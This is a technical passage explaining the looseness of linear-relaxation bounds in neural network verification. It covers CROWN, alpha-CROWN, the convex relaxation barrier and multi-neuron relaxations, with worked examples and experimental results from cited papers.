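With equal slopes on the example network, $y_1$ has the limits $[-1, 3]$ and $y_2$ has $[-2, 2]$. The margin lies between $1.5 - 0.75x_1 - 0.5x_2$ and $4.75 - 0.75x_1 - 0.5x_2$. The distance of 3.25 consists of 0.75 from $y_1$, 1 from $y_2$, 1.25 from $z_1$ and 0.25 from $z_2$. (The lower function has a minimum of 0.25, so equal slopes certify this network even though the area rule does not.)

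The slack at $(1,1)$ is only 0.5, half from $y_1$ and half from $z_2$. The chord for $z_1$ is exact at that corner, so $z_1$ adds no slack there, but the distance between the parallel bounds still includes 1.25 for it. That distance is therefore an upper limit on the slack at any input, and may be far above the slack at the input that determines the certificate.

Interval width is an even rougher guide. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (Li, Song and Li, 2026) compares a neuron with the limits $[-2, 18]$ and one with the limits $[-4, 4]$, with coefficients of equal size. Suppose the linear bound is smallest at an input where the first pre-activation is 8 and the second is 0. The chord is 1 above the ReLU at the first neuron and 2 above it at the second, so the neuron with the narrower interval adds twice as much looseness.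 The chord over the wide interval is never more than 1.8 above the ReLU, because the neuron is active over most of that interval.

Their experiments support measuring the distance at $\hat{x}$. They used branch and bound, a search that splits an unstable neuron into its on and off cases. On a wide network that classifies small photographs, measuring the distance at the centre of the ball instead raised the average number of branches from 52,884 to 79,847. The median stayed at 4, so a few difficult images account for the difference.

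### Intermediate bounds that are too wide

In the example network, half of the slack of 1.0 comes from limits on $y_1$ and $y_2$ that are wider than they need to be. CROWN puts $y_1$ in $[-2, 3]$ and $y_2$ in $[-3, 3]$, but their true ranges are $[0, 2]$ and $[-2, 2]$. With the true ranges, $y_1$ would be stable and the chord for $y_2$ would be lower. The linear bound would become $1.75 - x_1 - 0.5x_2$, which would raise its minimum to 0.25.

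The contributions of $y_1$ and $y_2$ at $(1,1)$ disappear, which removes 0.9. But the coefficient of $a_2$ changes from $-0.1$ to $-0.5$, so the contribution of $z_2$ rises from 0.1 to 0.5. A neuron's contribution depends on the current coefficients. Removing it also changes the coefficients of earlier neurons, so the bound may improve by less than the amount removed.

On the network from Marzari and colleagues, most of the slack comes from wide limits. Interval arithmetic puts the upper limit of $y_1$ at 28, while its true maximum is 22. With the true range, the same backward run gives a lower bound of $-34.55$ instead of $-42$, and the slack falls from 9 to 1.55.

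Some contributions are also easier to remove than others. Once $l$ and $u$ are known, the chord above an unstable ReLU is fixed, but the slope of the line below it remains free. Li, Song and Li therefore rank neurons by their upper-line contributions alone and leave the lower lines to an optimiser. Including both kinds, as the identity does, made the search much longer. On the problems that both versions solved, ranking by both kinds took an average of 43,855 branches on one photograph network and 976 on another, while ranking by upper lines alone took 578 and 9.

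### Dependence that a box leaves out

With the true ranges supplied, the example still has a slack of 0.5, all from $z_2$. This slack remains because the lines bound each neuron over its own interval, independently of the other neuron. Both $z_1$ and $z_2$ range over $[-2, 2]$, but since $z_1 = x_1 + x_2$ and $z_2 = x_1 - x_2$, they always satisfy $|z_1| + |z_2| \le 2$. The reachable pairs form a diamond with half the area of the square $[-2,2] \times [-2,2]$, but the two chords have to hold on the whole square, including the corner $(2, 2)$, which no input produces.

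A bound that only has to hold on the diamond can be tighter. With the true ranges for the second layer, the backward run reaches $3.75 - 1.5a_1 - 0.5a_2$. On the diamond,

$$1.5a_1 + 0.5a_2 \le 1.5 + 0.75z_1.$$

The left side is convex, so it is enough to check the four corners, where it equals 3, 1, 0 and 0 while the right side equals 3, 1.5, 0 and 1.5. The margin is then at least $2.25 - 0.75x_1 - 0.75x_2$, whose minimum is exactly 0.75. On this network, the wide limits and the square each account for 0.5 of the looseness. But this split depends on the order in which they are fixed. If CROWN's wide limits for $y_1$ and $y_2$ stay in place, switching from the square to the diamond raises the bound by only 0.1.

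Chiu and colleagues (2026) similarly divide the looseness of bound propagation into geometric and functional loss. Geometric loss arises when a verifier replaces the set of pre-activations that a layer can actually produce with a larger, simpler set. Functional loss arises when the linear function is a poor lower bound for the weighted sum of ReLUs on that simpler set. The slack from wide limits and the slack from the square are both geometric, because in both cases the lines must hold for combinations that never occur.

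Alpha-CROWN, which optimises the lower slopes, has no functional loss on a box. For a positive coefficient and an unstable neuron, the smallest value of the weighted ReLU is 0, which a line of slope 0 reproduces. For a negative coefficient, the smallest value occurs at $u$, where the chord is exact. CROWN's fixed lower slopes can cause functional loss, as they did for the margin $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ on $[-1, 3]$.

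The guarantee only concerns the minimum over the box, and an extreme case shows how little that can mean. Let $z_1$ and $z_2$ both equal the same quantity $z$, which ranges over $[-2, 2]$, and let the output be $\mathrm{ReLU}(z_1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(z_2)$. The output is always 0. Its minimum over the square is $-2$, and lower slope 0 reproduces this value, so there is no functional loss. With lower slope 1/2, the backward run gives

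$$\tfrac{1}{2}z - \big(\tfrac{1}{2}z + 1\big) = -1,$$

which is better because the final minimisation covers only the reachable pairs. No linear function that holds on the whole square can improve on $-1$. It can be at most $-2$ at the point $(0, 2)$ and at most 0 at $(0, -2)$, hence at most $-1$ halfway between them, at $(0,0)$, which is a reachable pair. Optimising slopes therefore recovers part of the slack, but there is a best value that any method relaxing neurons one at a time can reach.

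### Growth with the radius, the depth and the width

As long as every neuron is stable, the bound has no slack. Suppose a neuron's pre-activation ranges over $[c - r\epsilon,\, c + r\epsilon]$. It becomes unstable when $\epsilon$ exceeds $|c|/r$, and from then on the largest distance between the chord and the ReLU is

$$\frac{-lu}{u - l} = \frac{1}{2}\left(r\epsilon - \frac{c^2}{r\epsilon}\right).$$

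This gap starts at zero and approaches $r\epsilon/2$ as $\epsilon$ grows. A larger ball therefore makes more neurons unstable and moves the chords of the unstable ones further from the ReLU. In the example with the centre moved to $(0, 0.5)$, the slack is 0 at $\epsilon = 0.25$, 0.08 at 0.5, 0.21 at 0.75 and 0.36 at 1.

Chiu and colleagues (2026) attribute the weakness of linear bounds at large radii in trained networks to the same two effects. They computed margin bounds over a range of $\ell_2$ radii and averaged them over 20 images and all nine rival classes. Alpha-CROWN's bound was close to those of tighter methods at small radii but fell much faster as the radius grew.

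Depth makes the slack compound, because each layer's limits determine the lines used to compute the next layer's limits. To see this on the example, add a third layer that repeats the second layer's weights, $w_1 = b_1 + b_2$ and $w_2 = b_1 - b_2$:

| Layer | True ranges | CROWN's limits | Sum of widths, true | Sum of widths, CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $z_1, z_2$ | $[-2, 2],\ [-2, 2]$ | $[-2, 2],\ [-2, 2]$ | 8 | 8 |
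| $y_1, y_2$ | $[0, 2],\ [-2, 2]$ | $[-2, 3],\ [-3, 3]$ | 6 | 11 |
| $w_1, w_2$ | $[0, 4],\ [0, 2]$ | $[-4, 5],\ [-4.5, 4.4]$ | 6 | 17.9 |

The true ranges get narrower after the first layer and then keep the same total width, while CROWN's limits become almost three times as wide as the true ranges. Part of this growth comes from the area rule, whose lower lines allow negative ReLU outputs. Interval arithmetic gives a total width of 12 in the third layer.

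In a wider network, the identity has more terms. These terms are never negative, so they cannot cancel, whereas the neurons' real effects on the margin often cancel. As a rough estimate, take $n$ unstable neurons with similar intervals and coefficients of random sign and size $1/\sqrt{n}$. The sum of their real effects stays about the same size as $n$ grows, but the slack grows in proportion to $n \cdot 1/\sqrt{n} = \sqrt{n}$.

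The radii that Weng and colleagues measured are consistent with looseness that grows with both depth and width. With 20 neurons per hidden layer, the attack's perturbation was 2.6 times Fast-Lin's radius for two layers and 3.5 times for three. With 1,024 neurons, the ratios were 4.2 and 6.7. Part of each ratio may come from the attack, which doesn't always find the smallest adversarial perturbation. Comparison with exact solutions showed that its perturbations were 4% and 19% too large for the small networks, but nobody measured the excess for the large ones. The looseness also depends on the trained weights, and some training methods keep it small even in large networks.

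### What sampled limits reveal

Marzari and colleagues' sampled limits show how strongly the intermediate bounds affect the result on trained networks. They drew 350,000 random inputs from the ball and added a correction to each neuron's observed range for extremes that the sample had missed. The table gives average $\ell_\infty$ radii over ten images per network:

| Network (layers × neurons per hidden layer) | CROWN | CROWN with sampled limits | Ratio |
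|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2 × 1,024, ReLU | 0.0357 | 0.0558 | 1.6 |
| MNIST, 3 × 1,024, ReLU | 0.0311 | 0.0665 | 2.1 |
| MNIST, 2 × 1,024, tanh | 0.0183 | 0.0295 | 1.6 |
| MNIST, 3 × 1,024, tanh | 0.0124 | 0.0257 | 2.1 |
| MNIST, 4 × 1,024, sigmoid | 0.0198 | 0.0551 | 2.8 |
| CIFAR-10, 5 × 2,048, ReLU | 0.0024 | 0.0087 | 3.6 |
| CIFAR-10, 7 × 1,024, ReLU | 0.0020 | 0.0047 | 2.4 |

On the digit networks the ratio rises with depth, which fits Marzari and colleagues' explanation that errors in the limits compound in deeper layers. But compounding cannot explain the factor of 1.6 on the two-layer networks, because they have only one hidden layer and CROWN computes its limits exactly. The correction can make a sampled range wider than the true one, but that would loosen the lines. The factor must therefore come from sampled ranges that are too narrow to include every value the neurons can take.

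The sample probably misses much of the true range. According to Albool and Shoukry, a pre-activation's interval can be as wide as $\sqrt{12d}$ standard deviations when the $d$ inputs vary independently and uniformly. It reaches that maximum when all weights have equal magnitude. For the 784 pixels of a digit, the maximum is 97 standard deviations, but 350,000 random inputs would rarely produce a value more than five standard deviations from the mean. The sampled range would then cover about a tenth of the true one.

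The correction is meant to compensate by extrapolating from the spacing of the most extreme samples. It can fall short even with two inputs. When applied directly to the output of Marzari and colleagues' small network, it gave an upper limit of 18.83, slightly below the true maximum of 18.89. The stated 99% confidence relies on this extrapolation. It is hard to see why the extrapolation should be accurate in 784 dimensions, so the larger radii in the table are best read as estimates.

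For one image and the two-layer ReLU network, Marzari and colleagues also computed the exact range of each of the ten logits. Alpha-CROWN's bounds were on average 0.45 outside the exact ones, which made its intervals 39% wider than the true ranges. None of that slack comes from loose intermediate bounds, because the hidden-layer bounds in this network are exact.

With the sampled limits, the average distance fell to 0.19. The resulting intervals still contained the exact ranges of all ten logits, even though the lines were invalid for some inputs. A likely reason is that the inputs that push a logit to its extreme do not push most of the hidden neurons to theirs. If so, most of the slack in this network comes from allowing for combinations of extremes that no input produces, which is the kind of slack the diamond removed in the example.

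### Why Euclidean balls are the hardest case

Independent intervals fit an $\ell_2$ ball especially badly. The smallest box that contains an $n$-dimensional Euclidean ball of radius $\rho$ has the half-width $\rho$ in every coordinate. Its corners are at distance

$$\sqrt{\rho^2 + \dots + \rho^2} = \sqrt{n}\,\rho$$

from the centre. Chiu and colleagues (2025) describe the effect as an increase of the attack radius by up to a factor of $\sqrt{n}$, because lines that hold on the whole box also have to cover those corners.

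A margin with one ReLU per input shows what this does to a certificate. Let the margin be $M - \sum_i \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i)$, with the ball centred at the origin. Every input ranges over $[-\rho, \rho]$, so each chord is $(x_i + \rho)/2$ and the linear bound is

$$M - \frac{n\rho}{2} - \frac{1}{2}\sum_i x_i.$$

On the $\ell_\infty$ ball the bound is smallest where every $x_i$ equals $\rho$. It gives $M - n\rho$, which is the true minimum. On the $\ell_2$ ball, the sum of the $x_i$ is at most $\sqrt{n}\,\rho$, and the two minima differ:

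$$\text{certified: } M - \frac{n + \sqrt{n}}{2}\,\rho, \qquad \text{true: } M - \sqrt{n}\,\rho.$$

The true radius is therefore $(1 + \sqrt{n})/2$ times the certified one. With 784 inputs, that is a factor of 14.5.

The slack identity explains the difference between the two balls. The worst input in the $\ell_\infty$ ball puts every neuron at the upper end of its interval, where the chord is exact. The worst input in the $\ell_2$ ball has $x_i = \rho/\sqrt{n}$ for every $i$. This puts every neuron just above zero, close to where the chord is furthest from the ReLU, so each contributes nearly $\rho/2$ to the slack.

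The slopes are not at fault here. Keeping them and reducing the total intercept from $n\rho/2$ to $\sqrt{n}\,\rho/2$ would still give a valid bound on the ball, because

$$\sum_i \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i) - \frac{1}{2}\sum_i x_i = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i |x_i| \le \frac{\sqrt{n}}{2}\,\rho,$$

and it would reproduce the true minimum exactly. SDP-CROWN tightens the intercepts in this way.

The full factor of $\sqrt{n}$ applies when all coordinates have equal ranges. For an ellipsoid whose axes line up with the coordinates and have half-lengths $d_1, \dots, d_n$, Chiu and colleagues (2026) show that the box's radius is larger than the ellipsoid's by a factor of $\lVert d \rVert_2 / \lVert d \rVert_\infty$. If one half-length is 1 and 99 others are 0.01, the box's radius is only 0.5% larger.

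Loose bounds can leave most robust images uncertified. On a CIFAR-10 network with 65,000 neurons and an $\ell_2$ radius of $8/255$, alpha-CROWN certified 2.5% of the test images, while an attack failed on 72.5%. Simply multiplying the layers' Lipschitz constants, which training had kept small, certified 47.5%. On an MNIST network without such training, at radius 0.15, this cruder method certified no images and alpha-CROWN certified 3%, while the attack failed on 98%. Chiu and colleagues' verifier, combined with branch and bound, proved 86.5% of the images safe, so at least 83.5 of the 95 percentage points between alpha-CROWN and the attack are due to loose bounds.

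## Optimised slopes and the limit of relaxing neurons one at a time

On the example network, CROWN's bound of $-0.25$ is 1.0 below the true minimum. Half of that gap comes from the area rule, which gives both first-layer neurons a lower line of slope 1. *Fast and Complete* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) introduced alpha-CROWN, which searches for better slopes instead.

### Slopes as variables

Since every lower slope from 0 to 1 is sound, a backward run with any such slopes $\alpha$ gives a linear function $L(x, \alpha)$ that stays below the margin throughout the ball. Therefore

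$$\min_{x \in \text{ball}} g(x) \;\ge\; \max_{\alpha \in [0,1]^N} \; \min_{x \in \text{ball}} L(x, \alpha).$$

The inner minimum has a closed form, so only the slopes need a search. Alpha-CROWN uses projected gradient ascent, which works like the PGD attack but moves the slopes instead of the input, raises the certified bound instead of lowering the margin, and keeps every slope in $[0, 1]$. (The equation that Xu and colleagues print for the lower bound has a minimum over the slopes where it needs a maximum. Their description of the method is correct.)

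Every step of the search over slopes produces a valid bound, so a program can stop at any step and keep the best value so far. Stopping early only weakens the proof, whereas an attack stopped early may miss an adversarial example.

To follow the search by hand, give both first-layer neurons of the example network the same slope $\alpha$ in every run. The limits are then

$$y_1 \in [-2\alpha,\; 3], \qquad y_2 \in [-w,\; w] \quad \text{with } w = \max(2,\; 1 + 2\alpha),$$

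and the certified bound works out to $0.75 - \alpha$ for slopes above $1/2$ and $0.25$ for all smaller slopes. Starting from CROWN's slope of 1 with steps of 0.2, the search runs as follows:

| Slope $\alpha$ | Limits on $y_1$ | Limits on $y_2$ | Certified lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $[-2, 3]$ | $[-3, 3]$ | $-0.25$ |
| 0.8 | $[-1.6, 3]$ | $[-2.6, 2.6]$ | $-0.05$ |
| 0.6 | $[-1.2, 3]$ | $[-2.2, 2.2]$ | $0.15$ |
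| 0.4 | $[-0.8, 3]$ | $[-2, 2]$ | $0.25$ |

The network is certified after two steps. After the third, the gradient is zero and the search stops. A slope of 0 would still raise the lower limit on $y_1$ to its true value of 0, but the margin bound would not change, because it is smallest at the upper end of the interval, $y_1 = 3$, where the chord over the ReLU is exact whatever the lower end is.

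### Slopes for the margin and slopes for the limits

The final run, which starts from the margin, has its own slopes, and so do the earlier runs that compute the intermediate bounds. The slopes in the earlier runs affect the bound on the margin only by changing the limits $l$ and $u$ used to draw the lines in the final run.

In the example, only the slopes in the earlier runs matter. The final run reaches the first layer with the coefficients $-1.1$ and $-0.1$, so it uses only upper lines. The coefficient of $a_2$ may change with the slopes, but it never becomes positive. The whole gain from $-0.25$ to $0.25$ comes from narrowing the interval for $y_2$ from $[-3, 3]$ to $[-2, 2]$.

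Different runs may need different slopes for the same neuron. For example, one neuron in the next layer may compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$, which needs slope 0, while another computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) - z$, which needs slope 1. Giving every run its own slopes avoids a compromise between them but takes a lot of memory. In a seven-layer network with 1,000 unstable neurons in each hidden layer, the final run has 6,000 slopes, and the runs for the intermediate bounds would have 30 million in total. LeCates and Wu's Luna keeps separate slopes for lower and upper bounds, and optimises the slopes for the intermediate bounds together with those for the output.

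With one hidden layer, the limits do not depend on the slopes and $L(x, \alpha)$ is linear in them, so the bound is concave in $\alpha$ and gradient ascent can find the best slopes. With more layers, the run multiplies slopes from successive layers, and a coefficient may change sign along the way. LeCates and Wu therefore describe the general problem as nonconvex. Luna starts from CROWN's slopes, so the best bound it finds is at least as good as CROWN's.

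### The linear program behind the lines

How good can the slopes get? The answer comes from a linear program, a problem in which one minimises a linear function subject to linear constraints. It treats every value in the network as a free variable and replaces each unstable ReLU by its triangle:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{minimise} \quad & A^{(m-1)} h^{(m-1)} + d^{(m-1)} \\
\text{subject to} \quad & h^{(0)} = x \text{ lies in the ball}, \\
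& v^{(k)} = W^{(k)} h^{(k-1)} + c^{(k)}, \\
& h^{(k)}_i \ge 0, \quad h^{(k)}_i \ge v^{(k)}_i, \quad h^{(k)}_i \le \frac{u_i\,(v^{(k)}_i - l_i)}{u_i - l_i} \quad \text{for each unstable neuron.}
\end{aligned}$$

A stable neuron has its exact linear formula instead. (For an $\ell_2$ ball, the input constraint is curved, so the problem is convex but not linear.) The values the real network computes always satisfy these constraints, so the program's minimum is never above the true minimum margin. It may be lower, because other combinations of values also satisfy the constraints.

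On the example network, with the optimised limits $y_1 \in [0, 3]$ and $y_2 \in [-2, 2]$, one such combination occurs at the corner $x = (1, 1)$:

| | $z$ | $a$ | $y$ | $b$ | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real network | $(2, 0)$ | $(2, 0)$ | $(2, 2)$ | $(2, 2)$ | 0.75 |
| Permitted by the triangles | $(2, 0)$ | $(2, 1)$ | $(3, 1)$ | $(3, 1.5)$ | 0.25 |

The second row differs from the first because the triangle for $a_2$ allows $a_2$ to take any value from 0 to 1 when $z_2 = 0$. Taking $a_2 = 1$ raises $y_1$ by 1 and lowers $y_2$ by 1, and the triangle for $b_2$ offsets part of the decrease.

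The combination in the table proves that no choice of slopes can give a lower bound above 0.25. A backward run represents each neuron only by its bounding lines, so the resulting function also stays below the margin of any combination that satisfies the triangles. This combination satisfies them for every choice of slopes, because the upper limit of 3 on $y_1$ comes from upper lines alone and the limits on $y_2$ cannot be narrower than its true range, $[-2, 2]$. Alpha-CROWN therefore cannot remove the remaining slack of 0.5.

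### A backward run as a dual solution

The dual of a linear program finds lower bounds on the program's minimum by adding up its constraints. It gives each inequality a nonnegative weight, chosen so that the weighted sum reduces to "objective ≥ constant". Any such weights make the constant a valid lower bound, and the best weights make it equal to the minimum.

A backward run combines these inequalities layer by layer. If a neuron's coefficient $A_i$ is negative, the run adds the chord's inequality with weight $|A_i|$. If $A_i$ is positive, the run adds $h_i \ge v_i$ with weight $\alpha_i A_i$ and $h_i \ge 0$ with weight $(1 - \alpha_i) A_i$, which together give $A_i h_i \ge \alpha_i A_i v_i$. The slope $\alpha_i$ determines how the weight $A_i$ is divided between the two lower edges of the triangle.

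For the example, the weights are 1 on the chord for $b_2$, 1.5 and 0.5 on the chords for $a_1$ and $a_2$, and 1 and 0.5 on the constraints $x_1 \le 1$ and $x_2 \le 1$. Each of these inequalities has a constant of 1, so the bound is

$$4.75 - 1 - 1.5 - 0.5 - 1 - 0.5 = 0.25.$$

The combination in the table shows that the program's minimum is at most 0.25, and these weights show that it is at least 0.25.

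The dual has one option that a backward run lacks: it may put weight on the chord and on a lower edge of the same neuron. That never helps as long as the pre-activation stays within its limits. Adding $t$ units to both sides changes the bounding function by

$$t\left(\alpha v - \frac{u(v - l)}{u - l}\right),$$

which is never positive for $v$ between $l$ and $u$, since the lower line is below the chord there. The best dual solution can therefore do without such overlaps, which makes it a backward run with some choice of slopes. For fixed limits, the best slopes reach the program's minimum, as Xu and colleagues state on the strength of Salman and colleagues' analysis.

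The argument holds only if the relaxation of the earlier layers keeps $v$ within $[l, u]$. Limits computed by backward runs always meet this condition, because those runs are valid for every combination that the triangles permit, but limits from another source may not. Suppose an exact solver proves that $y_1 \le 2$ in the example. Salman and colleagues' version of the program includes the limits themselves as constraints, so it can use $a_1 + a_2 \le 2$ directly. This rules out the combination in the table and raises the minimum to 0.75, the true value. A backward run uses limits only to draw lines. Since $y_1$ is already stable, the new limit changes no line, and the bound stays at 0.25. The same problem arises when a verifier splits a neuron into its on and off cases, where Xu and colleagues note that the equivalence fails.

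### How a search can beat an exact solver

Xu and colleagues claim that alpha-CROWN can give a better bound than a linear-programming solver, even though gradient ascent does not always find the best slopes, and the example confirms this. With CROWN's limits, $y_1 \in [-2, 3]$ and $y_2 \in [-3, 3]$, the linear program's minimum is $-0.25$, attained at $a = (2, 1)$ and $b = (3, 2)$. An exact solver therefore gives the same bound as CROWN's single backward run, while alpha-CROWN reaches $0.25$.

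The solver is at a disadvantage because its limits $l$ and $u$ are fixed. If they were variables too, the chord's inequality would multiply and divide variables, and the program would no longer be linear. Alpha-CROWN recomputes the limits in every round, so it can use the gradient of the margin bound to improve them too. Xu and colleagues plot a run of 200 rounds in which alpha-CROWN's bound starts well below the linear program's and soon overtakes it. A second linear program with the improved limits gives a bound only slightly tighter than alpha-CROWN's. Xu and colleagues estimate that on a GPU the search is 10 to 100 times faster than solving a linear program.

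Alpha-CROWN cannot give a better bound than a solver that also computes every intermediate limit with its own linear program, starting from the first layer. These limits are the narrowest that can be proved using triangles, and narrower limits always give smaller triangles. In the example, the limits are $[0, 3]$ and $[-2, 2]$, so this procedure also gives 0.25, although it requires more computation.

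### The experiments of 2019

Salman and colleagues called this limit the "convex relaxation barrier". Their framework covers every method that relaxes each layer's activation functions separately, whether it works with the original minimisation or with a dual. The best lower bound within the framework is the minimum of the program that uses the tightest convex relaxation of each function.

Salman and colleagues prove that the dual method that Krishnamurthy Dvijotham and colleagues proposed in 2018 gives the same bound as the triangle relaxation, even though it takes the dual of the exact verification problem without relaxing the ReLUs first. The dual adds a weighted term for any mismatch between a neuron's output and its activation function, which leaves a separate minimisation of a linear expression over each neuron's graph. A linear expression has the same minimum over a graph as over the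 smallest convex region containing it, so replacing the ReLU with its triangle does not change the bound. The theorem also covers the sigmoid, tanh and step functions, polynomials, and max pooling over windows that do not overlap.

To test how much this limit matters in practice, "A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks" solved the linear programs exactly for trained ReLU networks, including one for each lower and upper bound of each hidden neuron. This took more than 22 years of processor time on a cluster of 1,000 machines. The paper compared the results with those of Wong and Kolter's single backward pass and a mixed-integer solver, which is exact if it finishes but was allowed only an hour per problem.

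The table gives their upper bounds on the robust error for handwritten digits. The robust error is the share of test images that the network misclassifies either as they are or after some permitted perturbation. Where the exact solver ran out of time, the true robust error is known only to lie in a range.

| Hidden layers and training | $\epsilon$ | True robust error | Linear programs throughout | Single backward pass |
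|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 100, ordinary | 0.02 | 10.2–13.5% | 26.4% | 35.1% |
| 2 × 100, on adversarial examples | 0.1 | 16.3–34.4% | 61.6% | 71.3% |
| 1 × 500, on adversarial examples | 0.1 | 14.4–30.8% | 60.1% | 67.5% |
| 2 × 100, on Wong and Kolter's bound | 0.1 | 14.5% | 17.2% | 18.3% |
| 2 × 100, on Wong and Kolter's bound | 0.3 | 59.9% | 60.2% | 66.9% |

In the network with one hidden layer, the two methods differ only in their slopes, because both have exact bounds on the inputs to its neurons. Optimal slopes certify another 7.4% of the images. The exact solver proved at least a further 29.3% safe, but no choice of slopes can certify those.

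Salman and colleagues conclude that the exact programs do not improve enough on the single pass to close the gap. This fairly describes the networks with ordinary or adversarial training, but on the network trained with Wong and Kolter's bound, the programs remove 6.7 of the 7 percentage points at $\epsilon = 0.3$. However, a network with a robust error of 60% is of little use.

They also compared certified radii with attacks, but only on ten images per dataset because of the computation required. The ratios of up to 5 come from digit networks with ordinary or adversarial training. The ratio was below 1.5 on digit networks trained with Wong and Kolter's bound, and 1.5 to 2 on all the networks for small photographs. The exact solver's results in the table are stronger evidence that most of the missing certificates exist, because they do not depend on how good an attack is.

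### What counts as one neuron

*The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues, 2020) shows that a fast method can pass the barrier while still relaxing one neuron at a time. Its relaxation relates a neuron's output to all the inputs that the pre-activation combines, whereas the triangle relates the output only to the pre-activation itself, a single number.

In the example, the neuron $a_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$ has two inputs in $[-1, 1]$. The chord gives $a_2 \le \tfrac{1}{2}(x_1 - x_2) + 1$. But two simpler inequalities also hold:

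$$a_2 \le 1 + x_1, \qquad a_2 \le 1 - x_2.$$

The second inequality holds because $x_1 \le 1$ gives $x_1 - x_2 \le 1 - x_2$, and $x_2 \le 1$ gives $0 \le 1 - x_2$. The chord is the average of the two inequalities' upper bounds, so the smaller bound is at least as tight as the chord everywhere. At the corner $(1, 1)$, the chord allows $a_2 = 1$, while the second inequality forces $a_2 = 0$, the true value.

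This removes all the remaining slack. With the optimised limits, the backward run reaches $3.75 - 1.5a_1 - 0.5a_2$. Using the chord for $a_1$ and the new inequality for $a_2$ gives

$$3.75 - 1.5\left(\frac{x_1 + x_2}{2} + 1\right) - 0.5\,(1 - x_2) = 1.75 - 0.75x_1 - 0.25x_2,$$

whose minimum over the square is 0.75, the true minimum margin.

The general theorem gives the smallest convex region that contains a neuron's inputs and output when each input ranges over its own interval. Its upper boundary is exact at every corner of the box of inputs, while the chord is only guaranteed to be exact at the two corners where the pre-activation is largest and smallest. The gap between them can grow with the number of inputs. For $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + \dots + x_n)$ with $n$ even and every input in $[-1, 1]$, the sum and the ReLU are both 0 at any corner where half the inputs are $1$ and half are $-1$,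 but the chord's upper bound there is $n/2$.

The region may need a huge number of inequalities. With $d$ inputs of nonzero weight, there can be up to $\lceil d/2 \rceil \binom{d}{\lceil d/2 \rceil}$ upper ones, which is 2 for two inputs, 1,260 for ten and about $5 \times 10^{30}$ for a hundred. A verifier never has to list them, because it can find the tightest one at a given point directly:

1. Start with every input at the end of its interval that makes the pre-activation largest.
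2. Sort the inputs by how far each has moved from its worst end, the end that makes the pre-activation smallest, as a fraction of its interval. Begin with the smallest fraction.
3. Move the inputs to their worst ends in this order, and stop at the first one that would make the pre-activation negative.

The inputs moved so far and the one that stopped the process determine the inequality. For $a_2$ at $(1, 1)$, the input $x_2$ is at its worst end, so it moves first and leaves a pre-activation of 0. Moving $x_1$ as well would lower the pre-activation to $-2$, so the process stops there and gives $a_2 \le 1 - x_2$. A refinement avoids the sorting and takes time proportional to the number of inputs.

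Tjandraatmadja and colleagues built two verifiers on this result, one that adds the inequalities to a linear program as needed and one that uses them in a fast backward pass. On a collection of image classifiers, even the fast verifier certified more images than the linear program that uses the triangle relaxation at every neuron.

The example favours the method because the inputs to its first layer vary independently. In deeper layers, the inputs to a neuron are the outputs of other neurons, but the theorem still treats their intervals as independent. The method therefore raises the limit on how tight the bounds can be but doesn't remove it. Salman and colleagues had already said that their framework doesn't cover relaxing a ReLU together with the linear layer before it. The framework also excludes splitting neurons and placing joint constraints on several of them. Their barrier applies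 to triangle relaxations and their counterparts for other activation functions, not to fast verification in general.

### Which functions allow exact bounds

Many networks can compute the same function, and some are easier to bound than others. For example, $|x|$ on $[-1, 1]$ can be computed as $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ or as $-x + 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$. With lower slopes fixed at 0, the first network gives the exact lower bound of 0, while the second gives $-1$. With a lower slope of $1/2$, the second network's bound becomes $-x + x = 0$, which is also exact.

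This raises the question of whether the right network could make the looseness disappear. Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*, study it for continuous piecewise linear functions, which are exactly the functions that finite ReLU networks compute. They call a relaxation precise for a network if its lower and upper bounds equal the function's true minimum and maximum on every box of inputs. For functions of one variable, the table shows whether every function in a class has at least one network with precise bounds:

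| Relaxation | Monotone functions | Convex functions | All piecewise linear functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval bound propagation | yes | no | no |
| CROWN with all lower slopes 0, or all 1 | yes | yes | unknown in 2023 |
| Triangles | yes | yes | unknown in 2023 |
| Smallest convex region for a whole layer | yes | yes | yes |

The negative results for intervals come from a 2022 paper by Matthew Mirman and colleagues, who showed that no ReLU network for $|x|$ has precise interval bounds. A convex function with $n$ linear pieces can be written as a linear function plus $n - 1$ ReLUs, one for each bend. Each ReLU can open to the left or to the right, which gives $2^{n-1}$ networks. Triangles give precise bounds for all of them, but with lower slopes fixed at 0, only one network of a closely related form has precise bounds.

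With two variables, triangles fail on a very simple function, the larger of two numbers. The natural network computes it as $\max(x, y) = y + \mathrm{ReLU}(x - y)$. If both inputs lie in $[0, 1]$, the chord gives

$$y + \frac{(x - y) + 1}{2} = \frac{x + y + 1}{2},$$

which reaches 1.5 at $(1, 1)$, although the true maximum is 1. Baader and colleagues prove that no finite ReLU network for this function has precise triangle bounds, however large it is. Yet the exact range is trivial to compute by hand, because the function increases in both variables and so has its extremes at two opposite corners of the box.

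The proof considers a small neighbourhood of a point on the line $x = y$. A finite network has finitely many bends, so the point and neighbourhood can be chosen so that every ReLU either never switches there or switches exactly on that line. Within the neighbourhood, one can replace the network by a single ReLU and a linear term without making the triangle bounds looser. The only network of that form that computes the maximum is $y + \mathrm{ReLU}(x - y)$, which was already shown to fail.

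The theorem rules out exact bounds, but the error may be small. The box on which the bound fails may be tiny, and the argument guarantees an error of only half its side. A 2020 result by Baader, Mirman and Vechev shows that for any continuous function on a closed, bounded region and any chosen tolerance, some ReLU network approximates the function and has interval bounds within that tolerance of the function's true range on every box. The result does not show that training would find such networks or that they would be small.

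Baader and colleagues describe their result as a limit on all single-neuron relaxations. This holds only if "single-neuron" means that the relaxation depends on the pre-activation alone. With Tjandraatmadja and colleagues' inequality $\mathrm{ReLU}(x - y) \le 1 - y$, the upper bound on the maximum becomes $y + 1 - y = 1$, which is exact. Tjandraatmadja and colleagues call this relaxation single-neuron, but Baader and colleagues list it with the multi-neuron methods because it uses several inputs jointly.

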